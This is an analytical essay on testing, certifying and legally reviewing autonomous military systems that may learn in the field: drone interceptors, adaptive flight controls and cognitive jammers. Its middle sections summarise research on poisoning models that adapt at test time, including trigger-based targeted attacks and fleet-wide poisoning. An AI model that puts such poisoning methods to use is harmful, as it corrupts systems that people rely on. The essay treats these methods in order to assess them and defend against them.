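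Officials should be careful when interpreting a red team's failure to defeat a model. Twenty unsuccessful attempts do not put an upper limit on an opponent's chance of success, because they aren't a random sample of what the opponent will try. They show only that this team found nothing with the time and access it had. It is more useful to record how long a team takes to find its first working countermeasure. If it needs two months without a copy of the model but three days with one, the army has a rough first guess at how long the model will last against an opponent.

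### An expiry date for the interceptor

Shelf life is the time after which the test evidence for a frozen model no longer supports its use. Suppose effective countermeasures against the interceptor arrive at random, one every 60 days on average (an illustrative figure). The chance that none has arrived $t$ days after release is

$$P(t) = e^{-t/60}$$

Setting this to 90% gives

$$t = -60 \ln 0.9 \approx 6.3 \text{ days}$$

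This is much shorter than the average, because random arrivals often come early.

| Days after release | Event at that point | Chance that a countermeasure has arrived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.3 | 90% confidence runs out | 10% |
| 14 | Maker and testers could have a new version ready | 21% |
| 24 | Technicians could have installed it on all 500 interceptors | 33% |
| 90 | Quarterly update | 78% |
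| 365 | First anniversary | 99.8% |

The 14-day row also applies after a countermeasure has appeared. If the maker starts retraining at once, there is a 21% chance that another will appear before the new version is ready, and the new version will not have been trained on it.

The formula assumes that countermeasures arrive at a constant rate, which is doubtful. The rate is probably low while the interceptors are in storage, and jumps when an opponent first sees one in action or recovers one. It would be reasonable to start the expiry period at first use in combat and restart it after a known loss, assuming a shorter average time to a countermeasure.

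The 60 days would also be hard to establish. If intelligence officers had counted three effective countermeasures against similar systems in 180 days, the average would be 60. But with only three events, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from about 21 to 291 days, so the shelf life could be anywhere from 2 to 31 days. An official who sees a single expiry date should ask how many events it is based on.

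An expiry date can simply mean that somebody has to check for a countermeasure by then. It doesn't have to mean that the interceptors stop working or that the maker retrains the model. Building in a forced end of life is a separate decision. If countermeasures appear at a constant rate, a check on day 6 that finds none allows another 6.3 days of use at the same confidence. The check can need only a few flights if the army can obtain or imitate the opponent's latest drone. Suppose the interceptor normally detects 90% of drones, and a countermeasure cuts that to 20%. Staff fly five interceptors at the new drone and raise the alarm if two or fewer detect it. They will catch the countermeasure 94% of the time and raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time.

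### Missed drones and wrong attacks

That check works because a large loss of effectiveness is easy to see. It is much less likely to catch a rise in unintended engagements. If the interceptor's wrong-acceptance rate climbs from 0.6% to 1.2%, five flights will almost certainly not show the increase, and even several hundred might not be enough to confirm it.

The two failures also call for different decisions. If a new paint scheme cuts detection from 90% to 40%, the interceptors still stop about four drones in ten. A commander with no better defence may sensibly keep using them, provided he knows the new figure and arranges for guns or shelters to deal with the rest. If the wrong-acceptance rate rises above the certified 1%, the claim that justified the release is false, and the people at risk include pilots uninvolved in the fighting. That is always a reason to withdraw the interceptor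 until somebody has fixed the model or certified it for narrower conditions. The army should therefore set one expiry date for the evidence on detection and another for the evidence on wrong acceptances. New types of civil aircraft may bring the second date forward even if the opponent does nothing.

A countermeasure meant only to hide a target can also cause attacks on the wrong target. An interceptor that loses its target turns away, but a weapon that keeps searching may select another target. The Ukrainian strikes on supply trucks take place on roads that civilians also use. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who warns that an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

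Retraining a model to recognise disguised targets can also do harm. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses must not extend what it has learned to school buses. If opponents disguise drones as geese and the maker retrains the interceptor to accept goose-like objects, it may catch more drones but also attack more geese. If the disguise is a light aeroplane, the same kind of retraining could lead the interceptor to attack a real one and kill someone. Testers therefore have to remeasure how often the model wrongly accepts something as a target after every repair, even if the maker describes the repair as an improvement in detection.

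### Does a short shelf life favour field learning?

If a model is good for 6.3 days and takes 14 to replace, the case for letting the interceptor learn in use looks strong. Moore similarly complained that little is gained if developers spend six months teaching a model about tyres and the opponent puts something else on the wings the next day. A model that adjusted itself might respond within the same raid.

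The difficulty is that the interceptor seldom finds out what it got wrong. When the model takes a disguised drone for a goose, the interceptor turns away, and its recordings look just like those of a correct rejection. Somebody on the ground has to notice that a drone got through, find the pictures and label them. Moore's own remedy was for military users to label new data and send it off to retrain a model, which amounts to a faster scheduled update. Field learning would also let opponents choose some of the lessons, since they control much of what the interceptor sees. (Deliberately corrupting a model through its training data is called poisoning.)

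A rough calculation shows how much speed is worth. Suppose work on a repair starts on the day a countermeasure appears and takes $D$ days, and the next countermeasure arrives on average 60 days after the repair is in place. The interceptors then spend this share of their time exposed to a countermeasure that nobody has dealt with:

$$\frac{D}{60+D}$$

Exposure is 75% with Moore's six months (180 days) and 29% with 24 days for retraining, testing and installation. With 3 days it would be 5%. Going from six months to 24 days removes 46 percentage points of exposure, and the army can still test every version before it flies. Field learning that adapted instantly and correctly would remove at most another 29 points. In practice it would remove less, and might add wrong attacks that nobody had measured.

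Faster updates are expensive, though. Updating about every 84 days, the army would need more than four new versions a year. If each version has to pass 299 fresh flights at $30,000 each, the testing alone would cost about $39 million a year, and finishing each round in ten days would take 30 flights a day. Programme managers will be tempted to save time by testing less. In March 2026 Britain announced £500,000 for a Ukrainian defence AI centre, which VPK.name describes as intended to shorten the path from front-line data to new drone software. The description gives no measured update time or error rate.

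The army could also reduce the delay by training and testing several different models in advance and keeping all but one secret. When a countermeasure appeared, crews would switch to a model the opponent had never seen. The car tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that patterns computed against one model often fail against another. The method would probably help less against tyres or stripes, which make an object differ from the training examples of any model trained on ordinary pictures.

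Field learning is easier to justify when the right answer arrives soon after the decision and does not depend on the opponent. A reusable drone that navigates by images of the ground can compare its estimated position with a satellite fix after it leaves the jammed area, and correct itself before the next flight. An interceptor that has mistaken a light aeroplane for a drone does not get the right answer in time to avoid hitting it.

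## What learning in the field does to test evidence

Field learning ranges from a camera system that adjusts to fog for a few seconds to a fleet of robots that keep changing one another's parameters. Tests before release can cover the fog adjustment fairly well but the fleet hardly at all. How much of the test evidence still applies depends on how far the changes reach and what information drives them.

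### From recalibration to shared updates

The mildest form of field learning recalibrates statistics. Many image models contain layers that rescale each internal signal $x$ before passing it on:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the signal's average and $\sigma$ its spread. A frozen model uses the values from its training data. Suppose these were 10 and 4 in clear weather, but in fog the signal's average is 6 and its spread is 1. A signal of 7 is strong for a foggy picture, but the frozen layer turns it into −0.75, which the rest of the model treats as weak. If the layer instead recomputes the average and spread from the latest batch of pictures, the result is +1. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found in *RDumb* that this recalibration alone raised a model's accuracy on heavily corrupted photographs from 18.0% to 31.5%.

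Recalibration doesn't change the other parameters, and the system can discard the new statistics after each batch. Testers can therefore treat it much like a memory that empties before every flight. But the model's answer for one picture depends on the other pictures in the batch. If they all show the same gull, the average is computed only from pictures of that gull. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* that recalibration with batches of only ten pictures cut accuracy on one of their five benchmarks from 54.7% to 49.6%.

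Test-time adaptation is the general name for methods that adjust a trained model using the unlabelled inputs it meets in use. Most of them go beyond recalibration and change the model's parameters by gradient steps:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{t-1};x_t)$$

The loss $L$ measures how bad the output is, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which $L$ rises fastest, and $\eta$ is the step size. In ordinary training, $L$ compares the output with the right answer. Nobody supplies right answers in the field, so Tent, a widely used method, uses the model's own uncertainty as the loss. Each step makes the model more confident in whatever it already tends to predict.

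Suppose the interceptor's model gives a light aeroplane a score of 0.60. The attack threshold is 0.7, so this score would not trigger an attack however long it lasted. In a toy version with one adjustable number and a step size of 1, four Tent steps on the same picture raise the score to 0.72, which is above the threshold, although the model has received no new information about the aeroplane.

Changes to a model spread furthest when a fleet shares them. Twenty patrol robots might each adapt to their own sector, send their parameters to a common server and install the average. Each robot then benefits from what the others learned in places it has never visited, but one robot's mistake can also affect the other 19.

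### Where the lessons come from

A single-use interceptor can adapt to the appearance of fog during its flight, because this requires only images, but it cannot learn from the outcome of its decision. An attack destroys the model, and rejecting an object does not reveal what the object was.

A reusable interceptor survives to use what it has learned, but it still needs reliable lessons. Suppose it treats any slow object up to twice the average size of the local birds as a bird, and after each new slow object of size $x_t$ it updates its stored average:

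$$m_t = 0.95\,m_{t-1} + 0.05\,x_t$$

The average moves 5% of the way towards each new observation. If an opponent supplies every observation, then after $n$ observations the average has moved $1-0.95^n$ of the distance to the opponent's chosen value. After 14 observations, it has moved 51% of the way.

Say the average starts at 60 centimetres and the opponent releases balloons 2 metres across. After seven balloons the average passes 1 metre, which is enough for the interceptor to treat a 2-metre drone as a bird. After 14 the average is about 132 centimetres. Real birds reduce the effect. If only one slow object in four is a balloon, the average settles around 95 centimetres, and the drone is still slightly too large to pass as a bird.

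Designers can make this harder by using a median. If seven of the last 20 objects were balloons, the median would still be the size of a bird, but 11 balloons would raise it to 2 metres. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes an earlier defence, MedBN, that applies the same idea to the statistics in a model's rescaling layers.

The same arithmetic applies to the 20 patrol robots. If an opponent controls what one robot learns and can push it all the way to a chosen value in every round, the fleet's average moves 5% of the remaining distance towards that value each round. After 14 rounds, the fleet is halfway there, although the opponent has never been near 19 of the robots. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) presents an attack on this kind of shared adaptation and points out that the lack of labels, which makes adaptation convenient, also exposes it to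 attack.

### The argument that learning cancels the evidence

The main objection to field learning has three premises:

1. A test result is evidence about the version that testers ran.
2. Field learning replaces that version with another.
3. The new version acts before anyone has tested it.

If all three hold, the system acts without test evidence of its own. The last two follow almost directly from the definition of field learning, so most of the dispute is about the first.

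Read strictly, the first premise proves too much. Testers fly some interceptors and the base uses others, yet nobody thinks the results expire when a crew opens a new crate. The results carry over because the two units have the same parameters and the same hardware, which is a good reason to expect the same behaviour. A model that has changed its parameters lacks that reason. The size of the change doesn't supply a new one, because a tiny adjustment that moves a score from 0.69 to 0.71 can turn a rejection into an attack. The objection therefore doesn't show that the new version is worse. It shows that somebody owes a further argument before the old results can count. (Lawyers raise a parallel objection about whether a legal review still covers a weapon that has changed itself.)

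Developers can try to supply that argument by certifying the learning rule and its limits instead of one set of parameters. Each trial then has to begin with a learning history. Suppose a reusable interceptor flies 60 patrols in a season, learning throughout, and testers want the same confidence as before in the 1% limit at the season's end. They could run 299 independent seasons and end each with one test encounter. Those 17,940 patrols would cost about $538 million at the illustrative $30,000 a flight. If the interceptor returned to its tested parameters after every patrol, each history would contain one patrol, and 299 patrols would be enough.

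Even 299 clean seasons would support a claim only about the average wrong-acceptance rate across learning histories. If 1 history in 200 produced a model that attacks every non-target and the rest produced perfect models, that average would be 0.5%, well inside the limit. An army with 500 interceptors should still expect two or three that attack every light aeroplane they meet. Units running the same frozen model share its errors, which fall on hard pictures, whereas learning in the field can concentrate errors in a few bad units that look like all the others. The sampled histories must also resemble those the model will have in use, some of which an opponent may choose.

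Assurance is easier when designers limit what the model can change or do. They might let the interceptor recalibrate its statistics but not change its other parameters, or add an onboard monitor that blocks certain actions regardless of what the model has learned.

A frozen model is also untested in a changed world, as developers can point out, but its test evidence is easier to update. If a new kind of aircraft appears, testers can fly one frozen interceptor against it many times, or several interceptors once each, and the results apply to all 500. If each interceptor has learned separately, testers can infer little about one from a test of another, and the one they tested may change again on its next patrol.

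Whether a learner outperforms a frozen model when conditions change is a question for experiments.

### What happens over long runs

Earlier researchers had mostly tested adaptation on short runs. Press and colleagues built a benchmark from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each run had 7.5 million pictures, ten times as many as the earlier benchmark. They applied two kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and noise, to each picture, and slowly increased one while reducing the other. They kept the difficulty roughly constant within each run so that a fall in accuracy would come from the adaptation, not from harder pictures. The 27 runs covered every combination of three levels of difficulty, three speeds of change and three orderings of the damage.

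They define collapse as accuracy below that of the same model without adaptation. These are some of their average accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Short benchmark | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recalibration only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
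| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Six of the seven earlier methods that take gradient steps collapsed on at least two of the three levels of long runs. ETA is the most worrying for a certifying official because it more than doubled the frozen model's accuracy on the short benchmark, but its accuracy fell to 1.1% on the medium level of the long runs. At 30 frames a second, the short benchmark is about seven hours of video and a long run is about 69 hours, so a week of trials with an hour's flying a day could have ended before the collapse appeared.

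EATA, the one method that had not collapsed, adds a penalty that keeps the parameters near their original values. It did collapse when the researchers used it on a different type of network, scoring 38.5% on the medium runs against 42.0% for the frozen model. A maker who changes the network inside a learning system therefore can't assume that the safeguard still works.

RDumb adapts the model much as ETA does, but restores the original parameters every 1,000 steps. It matched or beat more elaborate methods on every benchmark tried. On the medium runs, it was right more than twice as often as the frozen model, which supports the reply that freezing has drawbacks. RDumb is especially attractive for assurance because the system keeps returning to the version that testers examined, so they only have to study what can happen within 1,000 steps of a known start.

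But resets discard useful adaptation, and later researchers have tried to keep more of it. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, track how concentrated a model's predictions are in a few classes, a typical symptom of collapse. When the concentration exceeds its running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, and more of them if the excess is large. Combined with an existing method called ROID, it scored 22.2% on the hard runs, compared with 15.4% for ROID with fixed resets. Some newer methods collapsed in the same tests. PALM, from 2025, scored 1.6% on the easy runs, where the frozen model scored 33.9%. REM did very well on the easy and medium runs but averaged 11.0% on the hard ones, below the frozen model's 14.8%.

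A selective reset may be better for accuracy than a full reset but worse for test evidence, because it keeps the changes that field learning made to the earlier layers. The resulting model is a mixture that no one has tested. Bunched predictions are also ambiguous in war, since a run of "hostile drone" predictions during a raid might mean that the model has collapsed or that there are many hostile drones. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets improved accuracy in one experiment, which is reassuring about false alarms, but their images did not come from an opponent.

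Sójka and colleagues examined another popular protection, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher's parameters are a slow running average of the student's:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = 0.999\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + 0.001\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n$$

The teacher's update uses the birds-and-balloons formula with a smaller step. After 693 updates, the original parameters make up half of the teacher, and after 5,000 they make up less than 1%. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, and it passes their errors to the next student. In a simplified test, the student scored 27.3% on one pass through the damaged pictures but 7.9% when the researchers repeated the pass 20 times. The unadapted model scored 18.0% in both cases.

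Their remedy is to freeze the teacher and let only the student learn. That raised the long-run score to 31.3%. Across 40 long-run combinations of method, benchmark and batch size, the original methods ended at least one percentage point below the unadapted model 21 times, and the frozen-teacher versions did so three times. But freezing the teacher can also hold back a method that learns well, and it lowered CoTTA's score by 17.4 percentage points on one benchmark. A cautious programme might still accept that loss, because in a related experiment a slowly changing teacher was ahead of the frozen one after 20 repetitions but well behind it after 100.

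These tests show that the length of a trial can affect which system looks safe. They are artificial, with 1,000 classes or fewer, and accuracies of 10% or 20% don't directly indicate how an interceptor would perform.

### Forgetting and poisoning

A model's average score can hide new mistakes. Sójka and colleagues therefore count negative flips, which are pictures that the original model got right and the adapted one gets wrong. Suppose the original interceptor model is right about 990 of 1,000 objects. After a season, it corrects eight of its old mistakes but fails on six objects that it used to recognise. Its score has risen to 992, but it has become far more dangerous if all six are light aeroplanes.

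In most of the experiments, the negative-flip rate rose over time when the teacher was a running average and stayed steady when the teacher was frozen. Negative flips are a measurable form of catastrophic forgetting, and a programme could check for them whenever a reusable interceptor comes back. Before allowing the next launch, staff would run the adapted model on stored pictures that the certified version classified correctly, including many of rare aircraft.

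A model that learns in the field can forget without being attacked, but it can also be poisoned deliberately, and early studies of poisoning were alarming. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that adapting models generally remained vulnerable even after first processing clean data, so a first month without attacks would not protect a system.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, objected that earlier attackers had unrealistic advantages, such as a live view of the changing parameters or of other users' pictures. They gave their attacker only the original model and the answers to its own inputs, which it used to train an imitation of the current model. On one standard collection of small damaged images, the strongest attacks raised Tent's error rate from about 20% to over 70% and EATA's from 18% to 51%.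 The error rates of CoTTA and ROID barely changed, staying below 21% in every attack, while the frozen model's was 44% without any poisoning. A poisoned learner can therefore make fewer errors than an untouched frozen model, depending on which learning method the designers choose. On a harder collection, however, one attack raised CoTTA's error rate from 63% to 72%.

CoTTA collapsed on Press's long runs even without an attacker, so it cannot be considered safe. A programme has to test for poisoning and collapse separately.

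The attacker's position in the field also differs from the laboratory in two ways that favour the defender. An opponent who recovers an interceptor may obtain the original model, as Su and colleagues assume. But outside observers see only whether an interceptor attacks or turns away, whereas Su and colleagues' attacker received the full set of scores. Attackers in the field must also put the poison on a real object rather than directly into the pixels.

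Targeted poisoning is harder to detect. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack meant to make a model fail only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger, while its other predictions look normal. If an opponent did this to the reusable interceptor, the check against stored pictures would find nothing, because none of them would carry the trigger.

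### The X-15 and the F-15

Aircraft designers faced the problem of self-adjusting machines long before modern image models. The third X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, had a Honeywell controller that adjusted its own gains, the numbers that determine how strongly the controls respond to an error. This was sensible because a tail movement that does little in thin air can have a violent effect in the denser air lower down.

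On 15 November 1967 the X-15 drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about 230,000 feet. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin but went into an upside-down dive at Mach 4.7. According to The Aviationist's *That Time An X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin At Mach 5* (2017), the adaptive controller then made the aircraft oscillate as the air thickened, until aerodynamic forces broke it up, killing Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, a later NASA review, called it the only aerospace flight accident until then in which crew had died aboard a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

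NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the accident to an electrical fault in an onboard experiment, which disturbed the guidance and control systems, and describes the controller as a contributing factor. The controller had worked on earlier flights. This was the aircraft's 65th flight, and by the arithmetic used for the interceptor, 64 flights without a crash rule out only loss rates above about 4.6% per flight. Those flights also had not tested the learning rule in a hypersonic dive after a spin with a faulty electrical supply.

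Engineers kept working on adaptation after the accident. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the accident's conditions with a detailed simulation of the aircraft and its controller, then presented a design they could prove correct. Such proofs are possible because a flight controller adjusts relatively few numbers and engineers have equations for how an aircraft moves, whereas nobody has comparable equations for how pictures of light aeroplanes vary.

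NASA later tried neural networks on a heavily modified F-15, starting with one that engineers had trained on the ground and moving on to networks that learned in flight. The learning system used the difference between how the aircraft should have responded and how it did, so it received continuous and fairly reliable feedback during flight. *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control* reports that in 2006 researchers let the network learn in real time while they introduced failures through the flight controls. One kind of failure made the aircraft less stable, and another locked one of the movable tail surfaces in place.

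The results were mixed. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports that the earlier flights showed a potential benefit when damage made the aircraft unstable, but little or no benefit when control surfaces failed. The system was also prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections keep overshooting. Summary slides by NASA's Bosworth are more favourable. They report that the network's parameters moved in the right direction, that turbulence and sensor noise did not upset the learning, and that the safety system disconnected the network only after very aggressive movements by the pilot. But they also report that adapting to the frozen tail surface introduced the tendency to oscillate, and attribute this to the pilot and the system adapting at the same time.

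A pilot and a network that each correct errors well alone can make them worse when they act together. Suppose, for illustration, that each alone would correct 110% of any error, leaving a harmless 10% overshoot. If both act at once, they correct 220%, so the error comes back reversed and 20% larger. After four rounds it has roughly doubled. Testing the network with an autopilot that never adapts would not reveal this problem.

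The flights also revealed an ordinary modelling error. The real aircraft was more stable than the engineers' model, so the simulated damage was milder than planned. Researchers discovered this because they flew within a limited range of conditions, with a pilot who could take over.

### Jammers that learn new signals

Electronic warfare offers the best case for learning in use. A military aircraft protects itself from radar with a library of known signals and a jamming technique for each. When it meets a signal outside the library, it may have no effective response. In The National Interest, DARPA's then director, Arati Prabhakar, described how another aircraft usually records the signal, a laboratory works out a response, and the new technique reaches the fleet months or sometimes years later. An aircraft with a frozen jammer would be vulnerable to that radar until the update arrived.

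Unlike the interceptor, a jammer also gets a prompt sign of whether its action worked. In its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme, DARPA set out to build software that would isolate an unknown radar signal, work out the threat, transmit a countermeasure and judge the effect from the radar's visible behaviour. DARPA aimed to do the same against radio communications in a sister programme, BLADE.

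Suppose an enemy radio falls silent after 80% of attempts with a technique that works. It also falls silent after 30% of attempts with one that doesn't, because operators often stop talking anyway. If the software tries each technique five times and adopts it when the radio falls silent at least four times, it will adopt the one that works 74% of the time and the useless one 3% of the time. Five attempts may take seconds. An interceptor deciding whether to ram an aeroplane can't run a comparable trial.

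An opponent who understands the rule can falsify the feedback by going silent whenever the jammer tries something useless, then resuming on another channel. Some radars also change their behaviour in response to interference. Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* distinguishes these adaptive radars from ones that are merely unknown. Against an adaptive radar, a technique that worked five times may fail on the sixth because the radar has adapted, much as the F-15's pilot and network did. A jammer's mistakes can also kill people, because a jammer that misidentifies a signal could block friendly radios or civil air traffic control.

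There is little public evidence of how well these systems perform. RF Globalnet (2016) carries Lockheed Martin's account of a BLADE flight demonstration in a modified Piper Navajo, a small twin-engined aircraft. Over several hours, the system sensed, characterised and jammed test signals that included military radios, mobile phones and specialised data links, while more than 25 government representatives watched. Lockheed Martin calls the demonstration a success but does not give the success rate, the time taken to find a working technique or the number of signals jammed by mistake. For the radar programme, Mönch's *DARPA’s Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project* reports that BAE Systems claimed success in a "closed-loop test environment", with tests against the most advanced American radars still to come.

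In March 2026 the American defence companies L3Harris and Shield AI announced a simulation with real equipment in the loop, according to Taylor (2026), whose *Electronic warfare autonomy software demonstrated by L3Harris, Shield AI* draws on their statement. A live flight followed. Soha's Vietnamese report, *L3Harris và Shield AI trình diễn hệ thống AI tự điều khiển*, says the software rerouted drones around electronic threats in real time, and RBC-Ukraine adds that one payload helped to recognise unknown sources of radiation. A frozen model could also reroute a drone autonomously. Neither account gives an error rate or says that anything on board changed its parameters.

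This evidence would be comparatively cheap to produce, because a laboratory can generate thousands of new signals and let the jammer respond to each, whereas every interceptor trial needs a flight. If testers cleared the jammer's learned state before each of 299 randomly chosen new signals, the trials would test the learning rule itself, as developers of learning systems say certification should. Testers would also need a separate series of trials without clearing the learned state, long enough to look for collapse and forgetting, and another in which a red team responds to the jammer with false silences.

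## Legal review and state policy on weapons that learn in use

Before a state fields a weapon, its lawyers should ask whether using it would break the laws of war. Their answer covers a particular design and is based on particular test results. If the weapon then changes itself, the answer and the test results may no longer apply.

### The duty to review new weapons

The main duty comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Much of that law is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions (Anews, *Why is the world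 struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

None of these rules sets a maximum wrong-acceptance rate. Lawyers might find the interceptor lawful over an empty desert but unlawful beside a busy flying club, even with the same model and the same 1% limit. A useful review therefore states the conditions under which the weapon may be used, and these should match the operational design domain. If the lawyers assumed that air traffic control would clear crewed aircraft first, but the crew's instructions omit that step, the army is using the weapon in a way the lawyers never approved.

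Article 36 binds only states that have joined the protocol, and the United States and Turkey have not. The Pentagon's own policies still require legal review of American weapons. Reviewers apply the treaties the United States has joined and customary law, meaning general practices that states accept as legally binding. At UN talks in September 2026, Turkey said that each state should conduct reviews in line with its own obligations, according to an automatic, unofficial UN transcript.

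The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records Ukraine calling review an "emerging standard" of international law at the same talks. Ukraine also pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some members have none. Signing the protocol is therefore weak evidence that anyone examined a given weapon. Article 36 also does not require states to publish their findings, so outsiders can seldom check.

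### When a changed weapon counts as new

Article 36 does not specify how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), proposed that states should review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

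Delegates later debated which adjective should describe a change that requires review. Britain preferred "material" because lawyers who review weapons already use it, and Mozambique thought it might be clearer than "substantial". Whichever adjective is used, somebody has to measure a change's effect before the lawyers can decide whether it needs a review. The lawyers have no chance to decide if a model alters itself in flight and acts immediately.

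The overall error rate is also a poor measure of legal significance, because it can stay the same while the model goes from misidentifying geese to misidentifying light aeroplanes. A programme should therefore use the danger to people to decide when a new legal review is needed.

The change may also happen outside the weapon. The experts' final report defines these systems broadly, as weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find and attack a target without an operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this definition could make loosely connected sensors and analysis software subject to mandatory review, and that it is unclear whether governments intended this.

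Those components are worth looking at because a change in them can make mistaken attacks more frequent even when nothing on the interceptor has changed. Suppose a frozen onboard model wrongly accepts 2% of light aeroplanes as targets. The base launches interceptors at 100 non-targets a year, of which five are light aeroplanes, so it can expect to attack one about every ten years. Then the ground radar's software adjusts itself and starts reporting more slow aircraft, which raises the number of light aeroplanes among the 100 to 20. The base can now expect to attack one about every two and a half years.

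### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

The simplest solution is to forbid learning after the review. The lawyers then know which version they have approved, and improvements come in scheduled updates, which they can review again if the changes have a large enough effect. This delays improvements. For the interceptor, retraining, testing and installing a new model takes 24 days.

Lawyers could instead approve a range of permitted changes. This works when limiting what the weapon learns also limits what it can do. For example, a reusable drone might bomb a fixed ammunition depot and correct its navigation between flights. If learning can shift its aim by at most 30 metres, and all other errors together never exceed 20 metres, its bombs must land within 50 metres of the intended point (ignoring the blast). The lawyers can examine everything within that radius. A similar cap on the interceptor's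 parameters would be much less useful, because even small changes can reverse its decisions.

A third approach is to repeat the review when performance leaves set limits. The threshold for action then has to be stricter than the limit itself:

$$\text{threshold} = \text{limit} - \text{drift per patrol} \times \text{patrols between checks}$$

If the wrong-acceptance rate can rise by 0.05 percentage points per patrol and staff check every four patrols, a limit of 1% requires a threshold of 0.8%. If they check every 30 patrols, the rate can rise by 1.5 points between checks and no threshold is low enough. This holds only if staff can measure the rate accurately and it rises steadily, but an opponent who feeds the model misleading examples could make the rate rise much faster. Lawyers also need time to repeat a review, so the army should keep a copy of the approved parameters and restore it while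 they do so.

During the UN talks, Turkey proposed a middle course between banning learning in use and allowing it freely. The proposal would have let a human authorise either the modification or the later use of the modified system, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026. For a reusable interceptor, the model could adjust itself on patrol and an officer could approve the result before the next launch. That is close to a scheduled update, provided the interceptor doesn't act on the adjustment during the same patrol.

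But Turkey wanted the flexibility partly for periods when jamming degrades communications, and during those periods nobody can approve a new version until the weapon returns. An officer's approval would also be worth little without a test, because it establishes who is responsible for using the new version but not how often that version attacks aeroplanes.

### National policies and the Red Cross

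The US State Department's 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy asks states with self-learning or continuously updating military AI to ensure, for example through monitoring, that critical safety features have not degraded. The declaration is not a treaty, but 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Monitoring helps with a jammed weapon only if the weapon comes back, so that staff can check it between missions as they would under the third approach to legal review.

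The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, also interprets the Pentagon's directive on weapon autonomy as requiring new tests after machine learning changes a system's operating state. This supports the stricter reading of the directive, which doesn't mention field learning. However, the service doesn't write Pentagon policy, and officials could read the directive differently.

France's defence ethics committee set a different limit in its 2021 opinion. It rejected lethal weapons that can change their own operating rules, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use and that act without the military command assessing the situation. It would accept more limited autonomy under conditions. On that approach, the bomber's navigation correction looks acceptable, while an interceptor that broadened its own criteria for classifying drones as hostile would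 be much harder to justify. In Britain, JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, governs the ministry's own work and does not bind other states.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses on a weapon's effects. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Its working paper for the September talks, summarised by the ICRC (2026), also proposed limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. A hostile drone would qualify, so this limit could still allow the interceptor.

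It is less clear whether a ban on unpredictable weapons would allow the interceptor. Even a frozen image model can behave in ways its makers didn't expect, so freezing the parameters doesn't by itself make a weapon predictable. A model that learns in the field may be predictable enough if its changes have a small, known effect. Commanders need to be able to anticipate and limit the weapon's effects, and field learning usually makes this harder because each unit may end up different.

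### What the UN experts agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The December 2025 draft contained the clearest international wording on field learning so far. Under that draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

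The scope of the clause depends on the meaning of "mission parameters". For the interceptor, these include its 3-kilometre boundary and its instruction to attack only hostile drones. On a narrow reading, the model may adjust its internal numbers freely because the written instruction stays the same. But if those adjustments make it treat light aeroplanes as hostile drones, the instruction has changed in practice. The reference to machine learning makes little sense unless the clause covers at least some such changes.

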